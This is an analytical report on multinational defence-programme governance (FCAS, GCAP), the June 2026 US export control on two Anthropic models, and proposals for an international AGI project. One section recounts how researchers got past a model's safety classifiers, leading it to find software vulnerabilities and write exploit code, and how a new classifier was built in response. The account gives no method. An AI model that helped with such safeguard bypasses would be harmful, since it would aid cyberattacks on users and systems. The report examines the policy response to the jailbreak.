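Officials said that work on the combat cloud would continue. A European source told Reuters that the cloud and the other remaining systems would keep the name FCAS, so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead. Archambault doubts that much can continue in its old form. The engine, cloud and sensor teams had needed details of the fighter before they could build demonstrators, and their contracts had expired or soon would. He expects any continuation to need new objectives and perhaps new partners. Trappier was more dismissive of the cloud when he returned to the French Senate on 1 July, telling members that a cloud was only water vapour (Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026)).

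The break also affected the rest of the bargain that had given Dassault leadership of the fighter. Macron had linked the joint tank's future to the fighter's, and by July the tank project was in trouble too. France was reviewing its part in the Eurodrone, which Airbus leads, because of delays and rising costs.

Airbus moved first, launching Team Gen 6 at the Berlin air show on 11 June, three days after the news of the cancellation. Its partners were the missile maker MBDA and six German companies, including MTU and the electronics firm Hensoldt. A group of Spanish firms also joined (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). The eight companies had already asked the German defence minister for contracts by the second half of 2026 (Space War, *Firms to sign partnership for new fighter jet in Berlin Thursday*). Industry sources nevertheless said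 this was not an attempt to launch a new fighter (Hepher and Heine, 2026, *Airbus-led alliance lobbies Germany on fighter jet project*). By the autumn Airbus was still pressing for a decision and said it would follow Berlin and Madrid on the choice of partners (Aviation Week, *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan*). Industry sources have mentioned Sweden's Saab and the British-Italian-Japanese programme as possible partners.

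Trappier told the senators in July that Dassault had the skills to build the next fighter without Germany or Spain, but not the money to develop a completely new one alone. He was open to a partner from outside Europe if France led, and otherwise suggested developing the current Rafale into a "Super-Rafale". France needs a successor to the Rafale by about 2040 to carry its air-launched nuclear weapons, and Archambault thinks that date is now almost impossible to meet.

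## The Global Combat Air Programme: a treaty organisation for Britain, Italy and Japan

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter that they want in service by 2035, to replace the Typhoon in Britain and Italy and the Mitsubishi F-2 in Japan. Britain and Italy agreed to work together in 2019, and Japan joined them in December 2022 to form the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). While Dassault and Airbus argued over who would lead the competing Franco-German-Spanish fighter, the GCAP governments set up an international organisation to buy their aircraft, and their companies founded a single firm to design it.

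### Why the partners wanted a treaty

The Typhoon partners also have a joint agency and a joint company, but people who had worked with them thought neither had enough power. Brian Phillipson, who once ran the Eurofighter company, told British MPs that all four nations had to ratify decisions that were supposedly industry's to make, so officials could hold up the programme to gain something in an unrelated dispute. One resulting pause in production led to "a huge bill", according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025). In the committee's *Future Aviation Capabilities* (2024), Trevor Taylor of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, also described a slow process. A company with an idea had to ask the other companies, and once they agreed, the governments had to ask one another.

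Ministers signed the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* in Tokyo on 14 December 2023, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the text. All three parliaments had approved it by November 2024, according to the UK government. The convention created an organisation with legal personality, meaning that it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Britain's Ministry of Defence explained that such an organisation could place one contract for all three governments. Otherwise one state would have had to buy for the others, or each would have had to sign its own contract. Japan is not in NATO, so the partners could hardly have used a NATO agency, as the Typhoon states do. A memorandum would probably not have been enough, because the organisation's tax exemptions and immunity from lawsuits need the force of law.

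Tim Rowntree, a former director of the European procurement agency OCCAR, told the MPs that a treaty obligation is also very difficult for a new government to back out of. The Eurofighter had no treaty, and by his account its four partners had more than one change of government a year between them, each of which blocked the programme to some extent.

Rowntree's argument is weaker on money. The convention does not fix what each state must pay. The partners approve the programme phase by phase, and the organisation works from an annual budget, which Taylor regretted because it leaves finance ministries free to reconsider every year. A state can also withdraw. It must consult the others and then give written notice, and it leaves 12 months later unless the partners agree otherwise. It must meet its commitments until then and protect classified information afterwards. Unlike the SeaSparrow memorandum,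 the convention has no clause on whether a departing member may keep using the designs it has received.

### The steering committee and the agency

The organisation consists of a steering committee and an agency. The committee, on which each state has the same number of representatives, sets the direction and elects the agency's chief executive. The agency does the daily work, from the first design contracts to the disposal of the last aircraft. It turns the three states' requirements into work packages, signs the contracts with industry and supports exports. The states must share the senior posts evenly and may not try to influence the staff. The partners also agreed to put the headquarters in Britain, to choose a Japanese official as the agency's first chief executive and to have an Italian as the first leader of the joint company.

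The convention requires unanimity for several decisions, including opening talks with a possible new member, admitting it, amending the convention and dissolving the organisation. For everything else, it leaves the steering committee's "decision processes" to a "further arrangement" between the three governments. The partners do not appear to have published these arrangements, so it is unclear whether two of them can outvote the third on matters such as the aircraft's range or the choice of a supplier. The British government has promised decisions "made quickly and at the appropriate level", but most joint programmes require consensus, and three states that insist on equality have probably kept it for important decisions.

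An AI project could use such an organisation to own the data centre and run the joint model, so that no member controlled the machines alone. Under the GCAP terms, the host state could not lawfully search, seize or requisition the organisation's property, including its servers. But the convention leaves national arms-control laws in force, even for goods that the organisation itself ships abroad, so the host state could still refuse a licence to serve a user in another country.

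### When a partner objects to a sale

The three governments agreed to unusually supportive language on exports. Article 50 requires each government to support a partner's plan to sell to an outside buyer "to the maximum extent possible". If one has "concerns", all three must begin high-level consultations "without undue delay" and look for a solution. They must also set up a common export mechanism, which the agency will run.

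Taylor told the MPs that, as he understood it, the secret memoranda of earlier programmes let any partner veto an export, and that the new treaty pointed to a collective approach. The German government describes the Typhoon terms differently, saying that the seller has a right to find another supplier if a partner refuses to license its parts. The GCAP convention has no such clause. It also lacks the two-month deadline of the Franco-German-Spanish agreement. That agreement allows objections only in exceptional cases, while a GCAP government need only have concerns to object.

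The duty to support a sale applies only "in accordance with legal obligations and regulations" and with due regard for national security. The common mechanism can operate only as far as national laws allow. A government therefore does not break the treaty by refusing a licence for a sale that its own rules forbid. If the partners disagree about what the treaty requires, they can only consult again. Contract disputes with companies go to conciliation and, where possible, arbitration.

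If Britain wanted to sell the aircraft to Saudi Arabia, which has wanted to join the programme since 2023, it would ask its partners for support, and Japan might object because of a war in the region. The three governments would hold talks, which could last a month or several years. In the meantime, Japanese companies could not ship their parts without a Japanese licence, so Britain could not finish the aircraft. Britain could offer the Saudis a less capable version or try to replace the Japanese parts at its own expense, but it could not take the matter to a court. Its position would be much the same as when Germany blocked the Typhoon sale, except that Japan would have to explain its refusal to senior British and Italian officials early on.

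The convention may still change how governments behave, since they have all publicly accepted that exports matter to the programme's success. Nobody will know for years, because the partners have no aircraft to export yet and the further arrangement on exports may contain stricter rules than the convention.

### Japan's arms export rules

Japan was the partner most likely to obstruct sales. Until 2014 it refused almost all arms exports, a policy rooted in the antimilitarism that followed its defeat in 1945. It then loosened its rules, which made it easier to join international projects, but it still could not sell a jointly developed weapon directly to a third country.

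In March 2024 the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, said Britain and Italy saw sales to third countries as a way to lower the aircraft's price and had asked Japan to take the same approach (Grevatt 2024). His junior coalition partner, Komeito, worried that Japanese-made fighters would end up in countries at war, according to Geopolitical Monitor. The cabinet nevertheless approved exports of the new fighter on 26 March.

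The Japanese government argued that Japan had to be able to contribute "on an equal basis" to get an aircraft that met its defence needs, according to Overt Defense's *Japan Publishes Global Combat Air Programme Fighter Export Guidelines* (2024). A partner that brings no customers has less influence when the others want to save money on a feature that only it needs. Japan seems to have relaxed its export rules partly to gain more say over the design.

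The cabinet's decision covered only this fighter. Japan could sell it only to states that had signed an agreement with Tokyo on transfers of defence equipment and technology, of which there were 15 at the time (Breaking Defense's *Japan cabinet OKs country's first fighter export plan, for GCAP* (2024)). These states included the United Arab Emirates but not Saudi Arabia. Japan also ruled out sales to countries where fighting was under way, and the cabinet has to approve each sale separately.

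These conditions apply most clearly to aircraft that Japan sells. It is less certain how Japan would treat Japanese parts in aircraft that Britain or Italy sells. If it applied the same conditions, Japan would in effect choose the customers for all three countries, as the strictest partner in a joint programme tends to do. The condition about fighting could also cause trouble after delivery, if a customer goes to war and needs spare parts.

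Japanese politics has since shifted further in favour of arms exports. Komeito left the coalition in October 2025, and the ruling Liberal Democrats agreed with their new partner, the Japan Innovation Party, to abolish the general limits on the kinds of military equipment Japan may export. The party most likely to resist a controversial sale is therefore out of government. But the cabinet made the 2024 decision, and a later cabinet could reverse it without amending the convention. In the 2040s, Britain and Italy may depend on a Japanese government with quite different views on exports.

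### Edgewing and the freedom to modify

The companies' joint firm, Edgewing, is owned equally by BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement, which represents Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the wider Japanese aerospace industry. Edgewing is the aircraft's design authority, responsible for its engineering, airworthiness and certification in every phase (UK Defence Journal). The three national companies in GCAP gave this role to a firm that none of them controls, whereas Dassault wanted it for itself in the Franco-German-Spanish project.

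Herman Claesen of BAE told the MPs in 2024 that the joint firm would have more authority and more staff of its own than the Eurofighter company, where accountability had been "diluted". The three companies own the firm equally and have not explained publicly how they would settle a disagreement over a major design choice. They may agree more easily than Dassault and Airbus did, because all three have built combat aircraft and none had a finished national design to protect.

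Equal shares in Edgewing also do not guarantee equal work. Kadidal reports in *Japan, UK, and Italy form agency to oversee GCAP* that ministers agreed to divide the work according to each state's contributions, "under the spirit of equal partnership". Those two principles could conflict. Italian officials told visiting British MPs that equal workshare was imperative for them, while Taylor said that Britain had invested more than Italy. The British ministry preferred to stay flexible rather than allocate work at the very start, as the Typhoon programme had. This should let the partners choose better suppliers, but it postpones the argument about jobs.

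The convention has few rules on know-how. Article 5 obliges the partners to support transfers among themselves of all items and information "generated within the GCAP" (foreground knowledge), within the same legal limits as for exports. No article covers who owns that knowledge, whether a company may reuse it in another aircraft, or when a partner must share its background knowledge. The governments presumably left these matters to further arrangements and to the contracts with Edgewing. In its reply to the MPs, which the House of Commons Defence Committee published in March 2025, the British government wrote only that joint teams were working closely to develop "joint IP".

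In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan. National licences also govern technology transfers. Under the UK government's standing licence for the programme, British companies may send classified designs electronically only if they encrypt them and hold any clearance they need.

The partners attach most importance to what they call freedom of modification, each state's ability to change its own aircraft without asking the others. Tony Osborne, a journalist at *Aviation Week*, told a UK parliamentary committee that it was one of the principles behind the design. Britain had failed to get the F-35's source code, and a British minister told MPs that GCAP would let the country service and support its aircraft during a military crisis. Japan had worked almost exclusively with the United States on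 earlier defence projects, and Taylor said that the Japanese were more willing than the British to voice doubts about American reliability.

The convention gives no partner a right to modify the aircraft. The nearest provision lets the agency place contracts for "single or dual nation requirements", so one state could order a missile or a radar mode that the others did not want. This would improve on the Typhoon, where every upgrade needed the consent of all four nations, unless the partners have kept a right to object in some further arrangement.

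How far each state can modify the aircraft on its own will depend largely on engineering. Designers can separate the software that keeps the aircraft flying from the software that runs its sensors and weapons, so that a state can change the second without certifying the first again. Taylor said the partners wanted an open system of this kind, partly because they could then keep a more advanced version for themselves and export a simpler one. A partner would still need Edgewing's help to add a heavier or differently shaped missile, because the missile would affect how the aircraft flies. Each partner's industry owns part of Edgewing, whereas German engineers would have had to ask Dassault, a French company. Three air forces with three versions would also save less on spare parts and testing.

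### The British money arrives late

Taylor had expected formal development to begin in 2025, but the partners entered 2026 without a full contract. A British MP pointed out in a February question that Italy had approved €8.77 billion of initial funding (Parallel Parliament, *Global Combat Air Programme*, 2026). Britain had budgeted more than £12 billion over ten years but was slow to release it. The agency gave Edgewing a contract that ran only from 1 April to 30 June 2026. On 2 June an MP asked when the defence secretary would sign the full international contract. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied on 8 June but gave no date.

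The British government found the money on the day the programme was due to run out of cash, according to *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026). In early July the agency gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion (Military Embedded Systems, *Next-generation fighter design work funded under trinational program*), so the partners will need another large contract around the end of 2027. In September Edgewing gave an 18-month contract for sensors and communications to a consortium of electronics companies from the three countries (WebWire, *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*).

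The new structure let one agency place a single contract for three governments, as its founders wanted. But the treaty did not stop Britain from bringing the programme within a day of running out of money. Britain did this by delaying a spending decision, without withdrawing or breaking a promise. Any member of an AI project that owed the others computing power could delay in the same way.

The delay matters because BAE has said that meeting the 2035 date means developing the basic aircraft in half the time the F-35 and the Typhoon took. The agency has not yet had to deal with a refused export licence, an upgrade that only one state wants, or a member that leaves. The partners' power over each other's exports will grow as they decide who makes which part. Britain and Italy would do better to settle the export mechanism with Japan before those decisions.

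### Germany considers joining

Two days after the news that France and Germany had given up their joint fighter, Leonardo's chief executive, Lorenzo Mariani, said that Germany would be welcome in GCAP and would bring extra money and expertise, but he warned about the timing (Kington 2026, *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing*). Phillipson had told the MPs that admitting a partner during development would be "extremely disruptive" but could be manageable once production had begun.

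Canada became the programme's first observer in July, according to Shephard's *Leonardo chief balances praise and caution over Germany joining GCAP* (2026). The convention does not mention observers, but it provides for exploratory talks with interested states. A state that has not joined has no representatives on the steering committee. The companies also find a lower level of membership attractive. Claesen told a committee of the UK Parliament that new nations might join later "at a different tiering level" from the three founders.

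Germany began exploratory talks with Britain in the autumn, although internal government assessments reportedly favoured a project with Sweden and Spain (Satam (2026), in *Germany 'Exploring' GCAP Entry with UK, Reports Say*). On 8 October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled he was open to German membership. Berlin agreed to explore membership but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision", according to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026). Later that month Friedrich Merz visited Japan, which hoped for a German decision by the start of 2027. He noted that the three partners had already made substantial progress in dividing the industrial work (EconoTimes' *Merz Weighs German Role in Japan, Italy and Britain's GCAP Project* (2026)). That progress may be the main difficulty for Germany, which left the last project partly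 because it could not get the work and knowledge it wanted.

The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, met his British counterpart on 2 November and said he would talk to Italy and Japan in the following weeks (Marin (2026), in *Germania discută cu Italia şi Japonia*). Two weeks later Italy strongly denied a press report that it opposed giving Germany partner status (Kington (2026), in *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*). Italian officials said they wanted Germany to become a full member, and described observer status as a faster way to do so (D'Urso (2026), in *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*).

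Besides a share of the work, full membership would give Germany as many representatives on the steering committee as each founder and the power to block any later amendment or new member, including Saudi Arabia. If German companies also made essential parts, Germany could hold up exports as it did with the Typhoon. Britain would have some extra protection, because it and Germany both belong to the Franco-German-Spanish export agreement. If the Ministry of Defence identified GCAP as a programme under that agreement, the agreement's stricter limits on objections would bind Germany whenever Britain wanted to sell. Italy and Japan do not belong to the agreement, so Germany would owe them only the looser promise in the convention.

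## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two models made by the American company Anthropic, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for all its customers. Britain, Italy and Japan have promised to hold talks if one of them objects to a sale of their fighter, but the United States had made no such promise to anyone about AI models. Allied governments had not paid for the models' development, so they had even less claim to be consulted than Turkey had in the F-35 programme.

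### Ten days from a voluntary scheme to a ban

On 2 June Donald Trump issued an executive order on AI models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies would develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. Nothing in the order could be read as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing".

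A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, could use it. Fable was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked requests that might help an attacker.

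Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

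The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his letter to Anthropic on Friday 12 June. According to the letter, which News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes, Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and faced civil and criminal penalties for doing so without one. The restrictions covered nationals of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why they were necessary. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

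Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Fable became available again worldwide the next day, while Mythos remained limited to selected organisations.

### How an export rule can reach a website

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods with military uses. They also cover software and technology, including information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If an American company shows controlled drawings to a German engineer in California, this legally counts as an export to Germany, known as a "deemed export", even though nothing has crossed a border.

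The department usually imposes new controls by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by confidentially notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. They had never used one to cut off access for all foreigners worldwide.

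It is much less clear that someone who types a question into a model and reads the reply has received an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. A model's answer could also count as controlled technology if, for example, it contained information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item the answers would help make.

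Access is the remaining basis, and the weakest. The regulations require a "release" of technology, and the department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law covered remote access.

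The government could reply that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering software. A skilled programmer can, with much effort, work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is reasonable, but distillation may now be much easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic itself has complained of distillation by Chinese laboratories.

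Another weakness of Lutnick's letter is that one of the two provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that provision could justify stopping a Dutch hospital from using Fable. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and looks more suitable. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so judges may never decide whether these provisions justified it.

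For a joint AI project, the American government's clear legal power over exports of weights matters more than the doubt about its power over hosted access. If the partners trained their model in an American data centre, the government could require a licence for every foreign engineer who handled the weights, including engineers sent by states that had paid for the model. Lutnick's letter also covered re-export, so a partner that already held a copy abroad would have needed American consent to pass it on, much as Britain needs consent to export a missile with American parts.

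### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, and their location was not enough to establish it. A French student in Boston counts as a foreign person, but a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States does not. Because the letter covered destinations as well as people, an American using Fable on a trip to Paris would probably have needed a licence too. Other customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly through Anthropic. The order was already in force and carried penalties for any mistake, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

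The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by listing organisations instead of sorting individuals. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of the listed institutions and of Anthropic. A German employee of a listed American company could therefore use Mythos, even though German companies could not.

Allies probably benefited because Americans lost access too. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If Anthropic had already checked its users' nationality, as banks check their customers' identity, officials could have cut off only foreigners and would have faced much less pressure at home to relent. A state that relies on hosted access is safer if the host can't easily separate foreign users from its own.

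### What allied governments lost

Lutnick's letter exempted no ally, and there is no public sign that Washington consulted any of them first. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the suspension unilateral and without prior notice. Britain received no exemption despite having an unusually good case for one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release.

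The European Union had reached its own agreement with Anthropic in early June to give its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the American order followed within days. Anthropic could not guarantee the EU's access because it depended on what the US government would allow. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that on 1 July, after the controls had ended, a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to "intensifying" discussions with Anthropic about access.

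Most users lost little in practice, because they had used Fable for only three days and could return to Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor. The loss was greater in cybersecurity, where defenders wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, though it is hard to say by how much after so short an interruption. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large American firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Freifeld (2026).

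European politicians reacted more to the precedent than to the loss of the two models. The Commission said American controls should not be discriminatory, and its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The Next Web (2026) reported that French leaders called for more support for Mistral, the main European developer of frontier models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported calls for AI sovereignty from politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal of Macron's party and Jordan Bardella of the far right. Some proposed building a model jointly without the United States.

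Christakis disputed the alarm in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the controls might reflect a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response, but were not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He is probably right about the intention, since the order did not single out Europe and Americans also lost the models. But a government that depends on a foreign model has to plan for what the host state can do, whatever its motives were in this case.

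### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI received an export-control letter. It agreed to a government request for a limited release two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so the government did not have to defend its legal theory about hosted access in court. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, gives its understanding that the first users were all American companies. If so, a request from Washington delayed allied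 access just as an order would have.

### Was the danger serious enough?

Sacks, making the government's case, said that the jailbreak allowed "the operability of a cyber weapon", that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated it, and that Anthropic had put continued sales of the model above safety. He presented the export control as a last resort. According to Semafor, American officials also thought that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern is familiar to arms suppliers, who fear that an ally will let their goods reach someone else.

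Officials had good reason to be cautious. Mythos is powerful, Fable is the same model behind a set of filters, and Anthropic admits that it probably cannot make any filter perfect. If someone had found a way past all the filters, anyone with an account could have used something close to Mythos. Officials would have had little time to study the problem before attackers tried the same method.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the reported technique was much less dangerous than this. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it. It also said that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's department has not published evidence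 of its own.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. The government can count the classifier as a gain. Anthropic's critics in government could say that the company acted only under pressure, although it could presumably have built the same classifier in two weeks with the model still running.

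Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new controls. Other models with similar cyber capabilities reportedly faced no such controls. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 weaken this suspicion because they show that officials were worried about more than one company. Still, OpenAI could stage its release, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model it had already sold to the public.

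### Licensing in practice

Most critics accepted that the government should have some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic itself wanted the government to have this power, but under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Critics complained that Washington had created a licensing system, in which companies need official permission to release a model, without saying so or setting rules. The commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this when Trump signed the June order. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an opaque, "almost vibes-based system".

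The administration can answer that its order disclaims licensing and that the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. But it lifted them after Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, share information about jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Axios noted that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again. A company in this position has good reason to ask for the government's approval before its next release, even if the law does not require it.

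An open licensing system, even a strict one, would help allies more than the present one because they could read the criteria, apply for an exemption and object before a decision. The Typhoon partners at least knew that Germany was refusing to release the aircraft and could lobby ministers in Berlin. When a request is made privately to a company, a foreign government may not learn that there is a decision to contest.

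### No guaranteed access for allies

The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to advanced models at their summit in France that June, but disclosed few details. The United Arab Emirates also asked to take part in the process. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should apply similar standards together, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

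According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally trying to negotiate access did not know what the companies had already agreed with Washington.

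In mid-November the Commerce Department published a rule on remote access to chips rather than models. It restricts chip sales to data centres abroad that companies from embargoed countries such as China could use over the internet. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. A joint project that wanted to install advanced American chips in any of these countries would need Washington's permission before it could start training there.

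The same month, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* describes five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. The Dutch make the machines that print advanced chips, and Japan, Germany and South Korea supply other essentials for the chip industry, so allies could in principle demand access to models in return for their cooperation. By early December no allied government was publicly known to have a guaranteed right to use an American frontier model.

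## Proposals for an international AI project led by the United States

An ally that wants a guaranteed right to use American frontier models could try to become a part-owner of the project that makes them. The most detailed plan for such a project is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note by the philosopher Will MacAskill that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

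Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving allies meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States make the rest. MacAskill drafted a treaty and divided up the votes, so readers can check what the plan would do. He is sure that many of his details are wrong, and he does not plan to take the research further.

### Membership, money and votes

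MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essentials for making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Other states and large companies could buy in.

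The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models, and would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without its permission, so they would have no national model to fall back on.

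Each state's votes would match its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the eight other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that respect the limit on training and do not attack members, would receive 10 per cent. Later buyers could acquire the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies and individuals could buy shares and collect profits, but only countries could vote.

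A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include what values and limits the developers must build into the model, when to deploy it, when to release its weights, whether to hand the intellectual property to a private company, and whether an outside country is in good standing. In an arms programme, deciding whether a country is in good standing would correspond to deciding which third countries may buy the weapons.

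### Who could block a major decision

The draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's note requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the second condition, the founders' consent. The two-thirds rule alone gives the allies little protection, and how much depends on whose shares carry votes.

| Whose shares carry votes | Total votes | United States alone | United States and the eight other founders |
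|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Everyone's except the last 23 | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If all the equity counts, the United States and the eight other founders together hold 67 per cent, just above the threshold of 66.7. One founder could then block a decision by refusing to support it, as long as it held more than a third of a percentage point and no outsider voted with the United States. New Zealand might hold too little to do this, since it would have about 0.2 per cent if the eight shared their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies.

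The United States could easily overcome this veto with outsiders' votes. It needs only 14.7 more points, from any source, to win a major vote, and countries in good standing and later buyers would hold 33 between them. It could therefore win against all eight founding partners, for example by offering better access to a few large states that had bought in.

The allies would be worse off if companies bought the last 23 per cent. Those shares would carry no votes, so the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to decide everything alone. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen. But the project would sell these shares in stages, and the American share of the vote would be the same before any were sold, unless unsold shares count towards the total. The United States could therefore control major decisions from the first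 day, when the project would choose its developer and settle its basic rules. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so Washington could change the voting rules as well.

Requiring the founders' consent would prevent this. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block a deployment or a release of weights, however the non-founders voted. An ally negotiating such a treaty should care more about this clause than about a few extra percentage points of equity.

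### How Intelsat limited American control

The first Intelsat agreement had a voting rule that avoids this problem. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a satellite system with other countries. The United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreement in August 1964, and Comsat managed the system for them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, puts the opening American share of the votes at 60.1 per cent and says it could never fall below 50.5 per cent. The opening share was probably nearer 61 per cent, because newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the total, which would have reduced 60.1 per cent to just under half.

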